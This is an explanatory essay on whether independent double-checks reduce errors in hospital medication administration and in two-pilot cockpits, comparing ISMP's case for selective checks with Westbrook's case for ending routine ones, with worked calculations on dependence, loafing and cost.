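# Do Independent Double-Checks Reduce Errors? Evidence from Medicine and Aviation, and What It Predicts for Human Approval of AI Actions

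## What a double-check is and how its effect is measured

A double-check is a safety procedure in which two people verify the same task. Hospitals use it mainly for medicines. Before a nurse gives certain drugs, a second nurse checks the order, the dose and the syringe. Airlines build a version of it into every two-pilot flight. The practice takes a lot of staff time, and researchers disagree about how many errors it prevents, partly because they have measured different things under the same name.

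Relias Media's *Use these tips to prevent weight-based drug errors*, an article for emergency department staff, describes a typical hospital double-check. A 10-year-old boy who weighs 28 kg is prescribed 2.8 mg of morphine. The drug comes at 10 mg per milliliter, so the right volume is 0.28 ml, but the nurse draws up 2.8 ml, ten times as much. (The article gives both volumes in milligrams, but the arithmetic only works in milliliters.) A second nurse looks at the syringe, agrees with the calculation, and points out the concentration.

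When air traffic control clears an aircraft to an altitude, one pilot sets it and the other cross-checks the setting, according to SKYbrary's *Cross-Checking Process* (2025), an entry in an online aviation safety reference. The crew of a Boeing 737 missed this step on 4 December 2023, when they misjudged their approach to London Stansted and decided to break off the landing and climb away. They should have leveled off at 3,000 feet, but neither pilot set that altitude until the controller alerted them. The aircraft overshot by 1,000 feet, then descended back through 3,000 feet at almost 9,000 feet a minute. A "pull up" warning sounded just as the crew began to recover, 1,740 feet above the ground. They then landed normally.

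### Kinds of check

In a single check, one person verifies a task before anyone carries it out. In a double-check, two people verify it, either independently or together.

In an independent double-check, each person verifies the task without knowing what the other found. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organization that collects reports of medication errors, gives chemotherapy as an example in *Independent Double Checks*. A pharmacist recalculates the dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then goes back to the order, recalculates the dose separately, and compares the answer with what the pharmacy sent. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, likewise say that the second person must do any calculation without knowing the earlier one.

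In a primed double-check, which some writers call collaborative, the first person tells or shows the second what to expect. ISMP's example is a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" Whether a check is primed can depend on how the nurse words the request. One hospital medication safety officer surveyed for *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) suspected that nurses often ask a colleague to check "this morphine" when they should ask what the drug is.

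Nurses usually check against the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route (by mouth, into a vein and so on) and time. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-alert medications, which are drugs especially likely to cause serious harm if given wrongly, such as intravenous insulin or the blood thinner heparin. Many also require a second nurse for children, whose doses staff must calculate individually, typically from body weight.

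Psychologists have named several ways a second check can fail. Confirmation bias is the tendency to see what one expects to see, and a primed check makes it more likely. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because someone else shares responsibility for it. Making the checks independent may not prevent this, since each nurse still knows that a colleague will look too. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid instead of searching for information oneself, and it becomes relevant when the checker is reviewing something that software produced.

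### The two pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines the cockpit roles in its non-binding guidance, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out any deviation from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. The commander decides before each flight sector who will fly, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, so a junior pilot may monitor a senior one. The monitoring pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying". In *AC 120-71A* (2003), the FAA said this term "misses the point", because accident data and studies of crews had shown how important that pilot's monitoring is. An FAA safety alert from November 2015, *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF)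 and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, noted that operators' manuals still did not always define the two roles clearly.

Some of what the pilots do resembles a hospital double-check. One pilot reads out a checklist item, and the other looks at the control and answers. The FAA recommends answering with the actual setting, because a reply of "set" or "checked" gives less opportunity to confirm that the action was correct. It wants both pilots to verify critical items, such as flaps and altitude settings. One pilot should program the navigation computers before departure and the other should confirm the entries independently.

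Monitoring also continues throughout the flight, unlike the check of a syringe, and it includes a procedure for disagreement. If the pilot flying fails to respond to two successive challenges, an airline's rules may direct the pilot monitoring to take control. Findings from cockpits therefore apply only partly to hospital wards.

### Four outcomes

Studies of double-checking report four different outcomes, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

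Compliance is whether the check took place. It is the easiest measure to count, usually from signatures, but it reveals little about the check's quality. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2020), found that reported compliance ranged from 52% to 97% of administrations. Only three of the reviewed studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. A later review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, warns that a documented check is not necessarily independent or attentive.

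The detection rate is the share of existing errors that a check finds. Researchers must know how many errors there were to calculate it, so they generally plant the errors themselves.

The next measure is how many errors get past every check and reach the patient or the flight. Hospital studies usually count medication administration errors, which are doses given in a way that departs from the prescription, the preparation instructions or hospital policy. The unset altitude at Stansted is an aviation equivalent, because the aircraft flew where it should not have.

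Harm is the most important outcome and the one with the least data. Halligan and colleagues cite an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, 72% of which cause no harm. None of the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed had investigated whether double-checking changes the amount of harm. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals' Guidelines* points out that researchers tend to report what an error might have done if nobody had intercepted it. Such reports rate potential harm instead of counting injured patients.

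An invented example shows how far these outcomes can diverge. Suppose nurses on each of two wards prepare 1,000 doses, 100 of which contain an error. On Ward A, 95% of doses get a second signature, but most second nurses only glance at the syringe, and they find 20% of the errors in the doses they check. On Ward B, only 60% of doses get a second nurse, who works independently and finds 70% of the errors in those doses. Let *c* be the share of doses that are checked and *d* the share of errors in checked doses that the check finds. If errors are spread evenly over checked and unchecked doses, the number that reach patients is 100 × (1 − *c* × *d*).

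| Per 1,000 doses | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance (*c*) | 95% | 60% |
| Detection rate when a check happens (*d*) | 20% | 70% |
| Errors that reach patients | 81 | 58 |
| Patients harmed, if 2% of those errors do harm | 1.6 | 1.2 |

An auditor who counted signatures would prefer Ward A. The last row shows why so few studies try to measure harm. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study needs about 1,900 doses from each ward to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in errors at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 100,000 from each to have the same chance of detecting the difference in harm.

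People can also find a fair number of problems while skipping most of the steps in a double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants spotted or avoided a median of 6 out of 8 errors and hazards but performed a median of only 1 of the 7 double-check steps.

### Where the error counts come from

The easiest way to count errors is to use incident reports, which staff file when they notice that something has gone wrong. Most errors never appear in these reports, because an error that two nurses both miss usually goes unnoticed, and someone who does notice an error may not report it. Alsulami and colleagues describe a children's hospital in Glasgow that logged 195 medication errors in 65 months, or three a month. They also cite a British estimate that almost one in five administrations may involve an error. At that rate, a single ward giving 50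 doses a day would reach 195 errors in about three weeks.

Comparing error reports is uninformative when there are only a few. When one Australian hospital switched from double to single checks, staff filed five reports in seven months of double-checking and four in seven months of single-checking. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, which covers what appears to be the same study, adds that the investigators did not report the sample size needed to detect a difference. Reports also lack a denominator. In Glasgow, 130 of the 195 errors had got through despite a double-check, but that figure can't be used to judge the value of the check without knowing how many correct doses had also been double-checked.

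In a simulation, researchers know how many errors there are to find because they plant them, though they cannot measure harm. In *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran 41 two-hour sessions with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, with 640 opportunities to detect an error across 1,160 doses. They randomized the order in which the nurses worked under single-checking and independent double-checking, so a difference in detection rates is hard to attribute to anything except the kind of check. It is less certain that the result carries over to a real ward, because errors were far more frequent than in normal work, and people find it hard to keep watching for errors that rarely occur, according to the FAA's guidance for pilots. Some researchers run the simulation "in situ", using on-duty staff in their own department. *User-testing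 guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, a study of that type, explains that participants then still face the usual pressures and distractions.

Direct observation takes place during real care. In the protocol for a British study, *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026), a research nurse shadows a colleague for four to six hours and records each medicine, the kind of check and the time it took. The research nurse then compares the medicines given with those prescribed on the patient's chart. This catches errors that nobody on the ward noticed, and it can show whether a supposedly independent check was primed. But people may take more care while someone is watching. Nurses also choose to some extent which doses to check properly, so checked and unchecked doses may differ in difficulty. And an observer who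 sees a patient in imminent danger has to raise the alarm, as the SAM-I protocol requires, so the worst errors are interrupted.

Observation can also miss errors in the prescription itself. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes one such case. A doctor worked out that a four-year-old girl, Felicity, needed 1,500 units of the blood thinner dalteparin, but the order in the hospital's electronic system was for 15,000. Staff dispensed, checked and gave that dose five times over one weekend, and a later scan showed a new bleed in her brain. An observer who only compared the syringes with the prescription would have recorded all five doses as correct.

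A before-and-after study compares a ward before and after it changes its policy, so it tests the decision a hospital manager faces. Its weakness is that other things change in the same months. Fylan and colleagues plan to remove routine double-checks on six wards or services in three hospital trusts (the organizations that run public hospitals in England). Their program also adds training, posters, a ward "champion" and, where feasible, measures against interruptions. If errors fell, nobody could tell which change was responsible. They plan to observe 180 to 540 doses in each period and to run no statistical tests. The study is meant to prepare for a randomized trial.

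### Where the practice came from

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) dates early accounts of double-checking medicines to the United States in the 1960s. Hospitals there borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy, in which a backup component keeps a system working when the main one fails. Part of the appeal was that if two checkers miss errors independently, the chance that both miss the same one is the product of two small probabilities. Westbrook, who wants hospitals to drop the routine, says nobody tested the assumption in clinical settings before the practice spread around the world.

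Halligan and colleagues found little documentation of the history of double-checking in Britain, but understand that many English hospital trusts adopted it over the past 25 to 30 years, after investigations of particular errors recommended it. They suspect that each incident led a trust to add another drug to its list of those needing a double-check. The policies they collected from 82 trusts fit that account. All 82 require a double-check for at least some controlled drugs, where a second purpose is to prevent theft. Requirements for other medicines vary, with 78% of trusts requiring a double-check for all children's medicines and 77% for intravenous medicines. Although 63% say that the check must be independent, only 26% explain how to do an independent check or why independence matters.

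There are three current views on independent double-checks. ISMP would keep them only for the few drugs and tasks where an error would do the most harm and no better safeguard exists. Westbrook would end routine double-checks and let nurses decide when they want a second opinion, and the SAM-I researchers are testing how a ward could make that change safely. Others would redesign the check so that the second person does a different job from the first, for instance by asking whether a dose makes sense for the child as well as whether it matches the order.

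## The case for keeping independent double-checks

A June 2013 ISMP article called independent double-checks "undervalued and misused". In a fuller statement in June 2019, ISMP argued that the check is worth the time and effort if hospitals reserve it for the riskiest tasks, keep it independent, and never make it the only safeguard.

### A few well-placed checks

ISMP explicitly does not recommend a double-check for every high-alert medication, every child or every risky task, mainly because staff time is limited. Studies of failed double-checks repeatedly find that staff had too little time to do them properly, so each extra required check can make the others less thorough. If a ward can spare one hour of a second nurse's time per shift, that nurse can do twelve five-minute checks or sixty hurried one-minute checks. ISMP would choose the twelve and use them for drugs such as intravenous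 insulin, heparin, opioids and chemotherapy. By this standard, many hospitals require far too many double-checks, including the English trusts that require one for all children's medicines.

ISMP wants hospitals to decide first which error they are trying to catch, then whether a second person is the best way to catch it. Scanning barcodes at the bedside is more reliable than a second nurse for catching the wrong drug or the wrong patient. But a second nurse may be the best protection against a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a drug line connected to the wrong port.

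ISMP gives an example of a badly placed check from cancer care, where doses depend on the patient's body surface area. A hospital might find that the prescriber calculates this area, the electronic record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it and several pharmacists check it again, while nobody verifies that the drug is due on this day of this treatment cycle. Replacing one of the redundant checks with a check of the treatment day would take no extra work. Staff may still object, because people tend to think their own unit has exactly the right number of checks.

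ISMP also warns against adding a double-check as a quick fix after an accident. *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026), a Lean Blog essay by the hospital consultant Mark Graban, gives an example from surgery. After two wrong-side brain operations in 2007, Rhode Island Hospital added safeguards, including a second physician's review of the correct side. That November, a chief resident began a third operation on the wrong side of a patient's head. ISMP prefers that hospitals make errors difficult or impossible, for instance with physical barriers or computer alerts that staff cannot override.

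ISMP's recent guidance has concentrated on such measures. *Double Checks for High-Alert Medications* (2021), from ISMP's affiliate, the safety organization ECRI, repeated the 2019 position for a member considering moving away from double-checks. Since then, ISMP has added practices to its 2025–2026 list for community pharmacies on using a patient's weight to verify doses and making better use of technology. The three new items on its 2026–2027 list for hospitals concern drugs injected directly into a vein, the performance of barcode scanning, and safety culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*.

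Selective checks can miss errors in the steps they leave out, and placing the checks better cannot entirely prevent this. Graban retells a story he could not verify, posted by an anonymous nurse on an online forum. The nurse had to inject insulin under a patient's skin and give furosemide, a diuretic, into a vein. She scanned both vials correctly but then drew each drug into the syringe meant for the other. Her hospital required a second nurse to check insulin, so a colleague checked the patient, the insulin label, the order and the blood sugar, all of which were correct. But the insulin was already in the furosemide syringe, which nobody had to check, and it went into the vein. The patient recovered in intensive care.

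A double-check rule that applies only to insulin doesn't help when everyone believes the insulin is another drug. The second nurse might have caught the swap if she had watched the first one draw up both drugs, but that takes more time and makes the check less independent. Graban still wants hospitals to keep the second signature, because he thinks nobody should remove an inspection until something else has made the error impossible.

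### Errors with a private cause and errors with a shared one

ISMP distinguishes two origins of error, and how much a second checker can help depends largely on which one is involved. An endogenous error arises in one person's mind, from a random slip such as miscalculating a dose. A second person doing the same calculation will rarely make the same slip. An exogenous error arises from the surroundings, such as a confusing label, a badly presented order or a complicated task. The second checker works in the same surroundings and can easily repeat the mistake, even without knowing the first person's answer.

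A check can therefore be independent in ISMP's sense without being statistically independent. Keeping the first nurse's answer from the second prevents that answer from influencing the second check, but a misleading label can still lead both nurses to make the same mistake.

Many staff don't try to make their double-checks independent. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential to a good double-check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

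### The multiplication argument

If one checker misses a share *p* of errors, another misses a share *q*, and their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is *p* × *q*. Two people who each miss one error in 20 would together miss one in 400, and a third like them would reduce that to one in 8,000.

ISMP applies the same reasoning to a person who prepares a dose and a person who checks it. If 10% of doses contain an error and the checker finds 95% of the errors, the error rate falls to 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05), or one dose in 200. This assumes that staff check every dose. If they checked only 80% of doses, the rate would fall to 2.4%, almost five times ISMP's 0.5%.

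Engineers who study nuclear power plants have a standard method for working out what happens when two people's errors are related, called THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They write that if one person checks another and their errors are independent, the chance that both fail is the product of the two probabilities, but they call this situation "most unusual".

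They explain dependence using a man who checks his own tax return. If he re-adds a column of figures in the same direction, he is likely to repeat his mistake. If he adds from the bottom up, he is less likely to, although he may still misread a badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day and starts over, his arithmetic will be practically independent of the first attempt. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he will probably misread it the same way, however long he waits. In ISMP's terms, the delay helps with endogenous errors but does little for exogenous ones.

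THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Let *N* be the probability that the second person fails when nothing connects the two. If the first person has already failed, the second person's probability of failure rises to:

- (1 + 19*N*)/20 for low dependence
- (1 + 6*N*)/7 for moderate dependence
- (1 + *N*)/2 for high dependence

Each formula is a weighted average of *N* and certain failure. High dependence is equivalent to the second checker copying the first one's mistake half the time and working independently the other half. The share of copying is one in seven under moderate dependence and one in 20 under low dependence. The table applies the formulas to two checkers who each miss 5% of errors when working alone.

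| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate after the first has missed | Share of errors both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | 9.8% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 100% | 5% |

Even low dependence doubles the share of errors that get past both people, and high dependence multiplies it by more than ten. But with high dependence, two people still miss only about half as many errors as one. Dependence is therefore a good reason to distrust the figure of one in 400, but it doesn't by itself justify removing the second checker unless it is close to complete or their time would do more good elsewhere.

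Swain and Guttmann saw a case of complete dependence at an assembly plant. An inspector was supposed to look up the torque for a bolt in his own instructions and then watch the assembler tighten it. In practice, the assembler called over a friend, Joe, who asked him what the torque should be. The assembler then tightened the bolt while watching Joe's face instead of the meter, until Joe said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that the inspection caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

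The THERP formulas show how dependence works, but there is little evidence for their weights. Swain and Guttmann chose the weights because they gave believable results for nuclear plants, and described them as interim values. They developed these weights mainly for successive tasks by one person, although they also apply high dependence to some pairs of people, such as a worker and a colleague who reads out the instructions and checks the work.

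Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that engineers have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades without a documented technical basis for the weights. They made a first attempt to estimate the weights from data on students operating a simulated nuclear plant. In eight example pairs of actions, the estimated weight ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with THERP's 5% for low dependence. Each estimate rests on only one or two occasions when both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the results provide little evidence about double-checks by two nurses.

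Swain and Guttmann describe an older experiment with electronics inspectors that is closer to a double-check. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found about another 15%. If the inspections had been independent and equally good, the second would have found 45% of the remaining defects, or about 25% of the original total. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. Some defects were probably hard for everybody to see, which is enough to make inspectors miss the same ones even if they never speak to each other.

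### How much less careful two people can afford to be

Another objection is social loafing, which Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues cite as one reason independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal strategy. The multiplication argument lets us calculate how much loafing would cancel the benefit.

Let *m* be the share of errors that one careful person misses when working alone, and let *r* be the higher share that each member of a pair misses because of reduced effort. If their misses are independent, the pair misses a share *r*² of errors, so it misses fewer than the careful individual as long as *r*² is less than *m*.

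If a careful individual misses 5% of errors, two independent checkers will together miss fewer as long as each misses less than about 22%, which is more than four times the individual's rate. The margin is smaller when errors are hard to find. If a careful individual misses half of them, the pair loses its advantage once each member misses about 71%, or about 1.4 times as many.

Dependence and loafing also make each other's effects worse. With *m* still at 5%, putting *r* into the THERP formulas lowers the threshold from 22% to 20% for low dependence, 17% for moderate and 9% for high. A highly dependent pair therefore loses its advantage over one careful person if each member's miss rate rises from 5% to just over 9%. With complete dependence, any loss of effort makes the pair worse than one careful person.

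The calculation is slightly different when one person does the work and another checks it, as with a nurse who prepares a syringe. If the checker misses 10% of the errors, the check does harm only if the first person makes more than ten times as many errors as they would unchecked. If the checker misses half, it does harm if they make more than twice as many. Swain and Guttmann knew of no case in the type of work they studied where being checked made workers so careless that they would have been more reliable alone, although this is a common claim. They also had no objective data on how often checkers in nuclear plants miss errors, so they extrapolated from factory inspection and their own experience in weapons production.

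These thresholds only show when a pair misses fewer errors. They don't account for the second person's time, which that person could spend preventing other errors.

### Where the 95% comes from

ISMP says studies have found that independent double-checks detect "up to 95%" of errors, and it uses that upper limit in its example of an error rate falling from 10% to 0.5%. The two studies in its list that reached 95% were both about pharmacy work.

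In the first study, published in 1998, Campbell and colleagues tracked dispensing errors on control charts, graphs that help separate real changes from ordinary variation. ISMP reports that an independent double-check found 95% of the errors and reduced the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. Any errors missed by both people and by the researchers would make the detection rate look too high.

The second study, by the psychologist Tony Grasha and colleagues in 2001, avoided this problem by planting errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Checkers again found 95% of the errors, and neither workload nor time on shift affected the result. According to a summary of Grasha's work in Pharmacy Times (2002), each subsequent check also found 95%, and pharmacists made 21% fewer errors when they periodically checked themselves. His team also examined about 5,700 finished prescriptions awaiting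 collection and found an error rate of 4.2%, according to ISMP.

If a checker finds 95% of the errors that a colleague made in real work, that figure already includes the effect of their shared surroundings, so it doesn't need a THERP adjustment for dependence. If an experimenter planted the errors, the result may be too optimistic for exogenous errors, because the planted errors didn't come from a confusing label or noisy room that could also mislead the checker.

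Checking a drug at a hospital bedside is also very different from checking it in a pharmacy. A pharmacist can compare a finished product with an order on the counter. A nurse may have to interrupt another patient's care, and may need to check a pump, an injection line and the patient's identity as well as the drug. Detection rates for nurses in ISMP's own list vary widely. In simulations, a second nurse found as few as 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist, and double-checks found 33% of dosing errors but all wrong-vial errors.

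ISMP also lists a 2004 study by Jensen and colleagues of drug errors in anesthesia and measures to prevent them. According to ISMP, a second person's check had a detection rate of 58% and was the most effective single measure in the study. The figure comes from a review of errors that someone had already detected, so it is not a share of all the errors that occurred. If a double-check did catch 58% of all errors on a ward with ISMP's 10% error rate, it would reduce the rate to 4.2%, or about one dose in 24. That would be a large benefit, but the remaining rate would be more than eight times ISMP's one in 200.

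Koyama and colleagues' review, published two months after ISMP's statement, found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that six of the review's 13 studies measured only compliance, so they couldn't show whether the checks worked. By ISMP's count, the other seven all found fewer errors with double-checking. ISMP relied most on two that the reviewers had rated as good, an observational study of hospital inpatients and a randomized simulation.

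Seven results in the same direction are some evidence for the check, but this count gives a small, weak study as much influence as a strong one. ISMP accepts that many of the studies were poor. Five of the 13 relied at least partly on staff to report errors, and five had few participants or few errors. ISMP argues more persuasively that the research mostly tested a different policy from the one ISMP recommends. More than half of the studies looked at checks on all types of medicine, and only two looked at checks reserved for especially risky drugs.

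The same distinction matters for harm. Koyama and colleagues reasoned that even a large reduction in errors might prevent little harm, because most errors are harmless. ISMP answered that errors with the drugs it would select for double-checking are much more likely to be catastrophic. That is plausible, but neither side had the harm data to test it.

### The pilots' case for a second person

Airline pilots make a similar argument against proposals to fly large aircraft with one pilot for some or all of a flight. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, makes this case in *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* and a series of magazine articles. Its members' jobs are at stake, but it can cite experiments that compared crews of different sizes.

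Freeze (2022), in *Aviation's Safeguard*, describes a NASA and FAA experiment in which 36 pilots flew seven scenarios in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. One was a normal flight, and the others had problems ranging from a mild hydraulic leak to the failure of two generators. When something went wrong, pilots flying alone had a much higher workload than two-pilot crews, and errors increased with workload. ALPA adds that lone pilots dropped tasks and used checklists less. The pilots could overcome the problems, but they rated the workload and safety of flying alone in an emergency as unacceptable.

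Ground support did not solve the problem. Freeze cites a separate 2015 NASA analysis, which found that during an event such as a diversion, a lone pilot with ground support would have up to 24% more tasks than a captain in a normal two-pilot crew.

A second pilot can also take over if the first becomes ill. In January 2023 the captain of a United Airlines Boeing 777 fell ill about an hour after leaving Hawaii for San Francisco, and the first officer diverted to Honolulu and landed safely. Such an event is unlikely on any one flight, but Freeze notes that there are enough flights worldwide for several to happen each year.

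These are good reasons to keep two pilots, but they only partly support double-checks in hospitals. Removing the second pilot leaves the other with the work of two, whereas removing a second check leaves the first nurse's task unchanged and gives the second nurse more time for other patients. The closest parallel to a double-check is the monitoring pilot's job of catching the other pilot's errors, and the workload experiment does not measure the effect of that job separately.

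Freeze also points out that nobody keeps statistics on the accidents that pilots avert. Accidents are usually investigated, but a pilot who notices and corrects a wrong altitude may leave no record. Comparing accidents with and without a second pilot would also be hard, because large airliners must carry two.

Similarly, ISMP says some doubts about double-checks in hospitals come from staff who rarely find a mistake. But even with very effective checks, a nurse could work for a long time without finding one. Suppose one dose in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a nurse double-checks five doses per shift, and each check finds 95% of such errors. That nurse would find one about every 210 shifts, or roughly once a year in full-time work. A hospital with 500 such nurses would stop roughly 500 dangerous errors a year, although most of the nurses would remember one or none. The lack of records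 does not show that the real number is anywhere near that high.

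## The case for ending routine double-checks in hospitals

ISMP would have each hospital choose a short list of tasks that always need a second nurse. Johanna Westbrook, who studies health systems at Macquarie University in Sydney, would let the nurse who gives the drug decide whether one is needed. In her May 2026 article, she calls mandatory double-checking a low-value practice, meaning one that takes up staff time without improving patients' outcomes.

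Westbrook's case holds even if second nurses catch some errors. A nurse who spends six minutes checking a colleague's syringe can't use that time to watch for a patient getting worse or talk to a child's parents. The first nurse also has to find that colleague, often by interrupting another task, while the patient waits for pain relief or antibiotics. Double-checks have to prevent enough harm to make up for the lost time, interruptions and delays, and Westbrook thinks nobody has shown that they do. When her group observed nurses in Sydney, they found no link between required double-checks and fewer errors. But in their later simulation, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, pairs found more planted errors than nurses checking alone.

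She adds that the work has changed since the 1960s. More than 40% of Australian nurses now hold postgraduate qualifications, and hospitals have added electronic records, barcode scanning and better packaging. Yet many hospitals have lengthened their lists of drugs that a second nurse must check.

### What a second check costs

The most cited time estimate comes from Westbrook's observations in 2016 at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Observers timed the second nurse on 803 doses, from joining the check to finishing it. The average was 6.4 minutes, with intravenous drugs taking 7.9 minutes and other drugs 5.5. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and its policy required a double-check for 69.3% of the doses in the study. At that rate, the second nurses would do about 1,247 checks a day, taking 133 hours, or about 17 eight-hour shifts. At A$55.21 per hour of nursing time, this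 would cost about A$2.7 million a year.

In her May 2026 article, Westbrook cites the same study but gives higher figures: more than 3,000 doses a day, 6–9 minutes per check, about 300 nurse-hours a day and A$4.5 million a year. She doesn't explain the increase. The larger number of doses accounts for only part of it, as the table shows.

| Doses a day | Share double-checked | Minutes per check | Nurse-hours a day |
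|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 69.3% | 6.4 | 133 |
| 3,000 | 69.3% | 6.4 | 222 |
| 3,000 | 90% | 6.4 | 288 |
| 3,000 | 69.3% | 9 | 312 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 6.4 | 320 |

To reach 300 hours, nurses would have to double-check nearly every dose or spend almost nine minutes on each check. But at the original hourly rate, 222 hours a day would cost A$4.5 million, so her two new figures seem to rest on different assumptions. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* announces a A$5 million program, led by Westbrook, to replace double-checks at 10 hospitals. The university expects to free more than 500,000 nursing hours a year, or about 137 hours per hospital per day, which is closer to the original estimate. The 133-hour figure is the safest to use because its inputs are known.

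That figure leaves out the time spent finding a second nurse, so the rule takes up more time than that. But ending it would not save all of that time, because nurses would still ask for some checks. In Sydney, they double-checked 26% of the doses for which the policy made checking optional. If they did the same with the doses for which it was required, the saving would fall from 133 hours to about 98.

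The estimate may not apply to adult wards either, since children's doses need more calculation. A small study on a geriatric ward found that single checks saved 17 hours per 1,000 doses, whereas the Sydney checks took 107 hours per 1,000. The SAM-I researchers nevertheless quote the 6.4 minutes in their ISRCTN trial register entry (2026), alongside an estimate that double-checking costs England's National Health Service (NHS) between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year. The upper figure is about three times the lower one, which suggests how rough such national totals are.

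Whether the time is well spent depends on the drug. Suppose a check prevents one error per 100 doses, and one in 50 of those errors would have injured the patient. At the Sydney rates, preventing one injury takes 5,000 checks, about 530 hours of nursing time and A$29,000. If the hospital checks only drugs for which one error in five causes an injury, preventing one takes 500 checks and about 53 hours. The error and injury rates are invented, but they show why the cost argument is much stronger against checking every child's medicine than against checking a few very dangerous drugs.

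### How a Michigan hospital came to stop

*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes why Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan, stopped double-checking dangerous drugs. Over five years, staff had completed at least four projects to get nurses to follow the independent double-check procedure. They had also shortened the list of drugs that needed it. Nurses liked the shorter list, but error rates did not noticeably change.

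In the summer of 2019, a medication error in the pediatric intensive care unit led to yet another investigation. This time the hospital put a human factors specialist in charge, someone who studies how people interact with their tasks, equipment and surroundings. The team planned to find and remove the obstacles to proper double-checks, but they found so many that they searched the nursing literature for a hospital that had overcome them. The results were inconsistent at best, and the team reported that none of the studies ISMP cited had taken place on a nursing unit.

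The team then read about social loafing and about a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, in which people short of time work faster and less carefully when they believe someone else will be thorough. They concluded that the second nurse might be making the first one more careless. They also wrote that nothing in the literature supported applying redundancy to people. That is an overstatement, because Swain and Guttmann had worked out in 1980 how much a second person could add under different degrees of dependence.

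The hospital's software made matters worse by locking the computer when a nurse scanned a drug on the list, until a second nurse signed. Nurses took 2 to 32 minutes to find a colleague, averaging 7.5 minutes. Meanwhile, the patient waited for the drug, and the first nurse could not use the computer for anything else. Documenting the check took another 5.25 to 8.5 minutes.

The unit went back to single checks, and nurses called a colleague only when they had a question. The trial left out cardiac intensive care patients, chemotherapy, intravenous nutrition and lipids. Nurses spent 95% less time looking for a colleague, which saved roughly five hours a day when the unit was half full.

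### What happened afterwards

Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, reviewed 37,968 high-risk medication administrations to 4,417 patients over 40 months. They found no significant difference between double-checking and single-checking in reported medication events, length of stay or deaths. A double-check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check.

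The share of nurses who favored single checks rose from 59% to 94%, but most of the increase came before they had tried single-checking. In the 2021 article, support rose from 58% to 91% after staff heard a presentation on the evidence, and was still 92% after a year of single-checking.

The Michigan result challenges ISMP more directly than the Sydney study does. ISMP had complained that researchers mostly tested blanket policies, but the Michigan hospital had already restricted double-checks to selected high-risk drugs. When it removed checks from that list, nobody saw an increase in harm.

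The study by Konwinski and colleagues could have missed harm, because staff report only a small fraction of errors. Its 95% confidence interval for reported events is 0.02% to 0.08%, which appears to describe the event rate. That suggests about one report per 2,000 doses, or around 19 in the whole study. Observers in Sydney recorded about 72 errors per 100 doses of drugs that required a double-check, though they also counted minor departures from hospital policy.

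With so few reports, the study could easily have missed a large change. If about half the doses fell in each period, staff would have reported nine or ten events under double-checking. If the true rate had then doubled, a standard test would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting the increase. The test would have had an 80% chance only if the rate had risen to about 2.7 times its old level.

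Removing the second nurse may also have reduced reporting. A second nurse who finds an error may report it or prompt the first nurse to. A nurse working alone won't report a mistake that they don't notice, so errors could rise while the number of reports stays level.

Hospitals record deaths and length of stay even when nobody reports an error, but in intensive care both depend mostly on how ill the patients are. If 2% of the children died under double-checking, for example, single-checking would have had to cause about 30 extra deaths for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting them. The results make that many extra deaths unlikely, but they can't rule out a few serious injuries.

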